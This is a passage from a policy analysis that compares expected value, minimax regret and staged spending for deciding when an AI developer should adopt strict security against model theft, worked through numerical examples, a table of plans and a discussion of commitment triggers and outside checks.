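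In the original example, if a company went without strict security and gains compounded, its regret would be 20, because spending 5 would have saved 25. Its regret would be only 2.5 if it had strict security and the gains faded. Strict security is therefore the better choice under minimax regret.

With two choices and two outcomes, minimax regret gives the same answer as assuming that *q* is 50 per cent, even though it requires no explicit estimate of *q*. That is far above the 11 per cent needed to justify strict security on expected value here, so the two rules agree for any *q* above 11 per cent. They disagree over a wider range of *q* when security is less effective. If *d* is 0.1, strict security is still the better choice under minimax regret, but under expected value it is better only if *q* is above 44 per cent.

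Minimax regret also ignores evidence about *q*, so its recommendation would not change if new studies cut *q* from 40 per cent to 2 per cent. Both rules are sensitive to the worst loss assumed. If L_c is 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even *q* falls from 11 to 1 per cent, and minimax regret recommends strict security even if it cuts the risk by only 1 percentage point. Someone who doubts that the loss could be so large has good reason to question the recommendation.

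Staged spending is a way to use the money, not another method for judging risk. It separates the slow preparations from the burdensome rules. In the table, the cost of 5 is made up of 1 for preparation, which has to happen now, and 4 for running under strict rules, spread evenly over the period. Clear evidence about compounding arrives halfway through. The last column shows the largest possible regret, and the other figures show the expected net benefit compared with ordinary security.

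| Plan | *q* = 5% | *q* = 10% | *q* = 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Strict security throughout | −1.4 | −0.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Prepare now, tighten only if gains compound | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 10.5 |
| Strict security now, relaxed if gains fade | −0.7 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Starting strict and relaxing later is the best plan at 10 and 20 per cent, and it has the smallest possible regret. Its break-even *q* is 8 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for committing to strict rules throughout. The company can drop an access rule if the evidence doesn't support it, but it can't undo a theft that happened while it waited for that evidence.

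When *q* is 5 per cent, expected value favours ordinary security, but minimax regret does not. Cheaper preparation would change the expected-value result. If preparation cost 0.4 and the strict rules cost 4.6, preparing now and tightening later would have the best expected value for any *q* between about 4 and 9 per cent.

These results assume a choice between two levels of security. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when a decision-maker can choose from a continuous range instead of all or nothing. A company could add security measures one at a time as *q* rises, starting with those that prevent thefts most cheaply.

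Staging also relies on the company following its plan. Staff at a company that expects to relax its rules may press for that before the evidence is clear. A company that plans to tighten them later will face the decision just as its research is speeding up, when each week of delay sets it back the most. Fixing the trigger in advance and having an outsider check whether a model has reached it would make the later step more credible. An outside requirement would also help with the three-developer problem, because each company could see that its rivals had to tighten at the same point.
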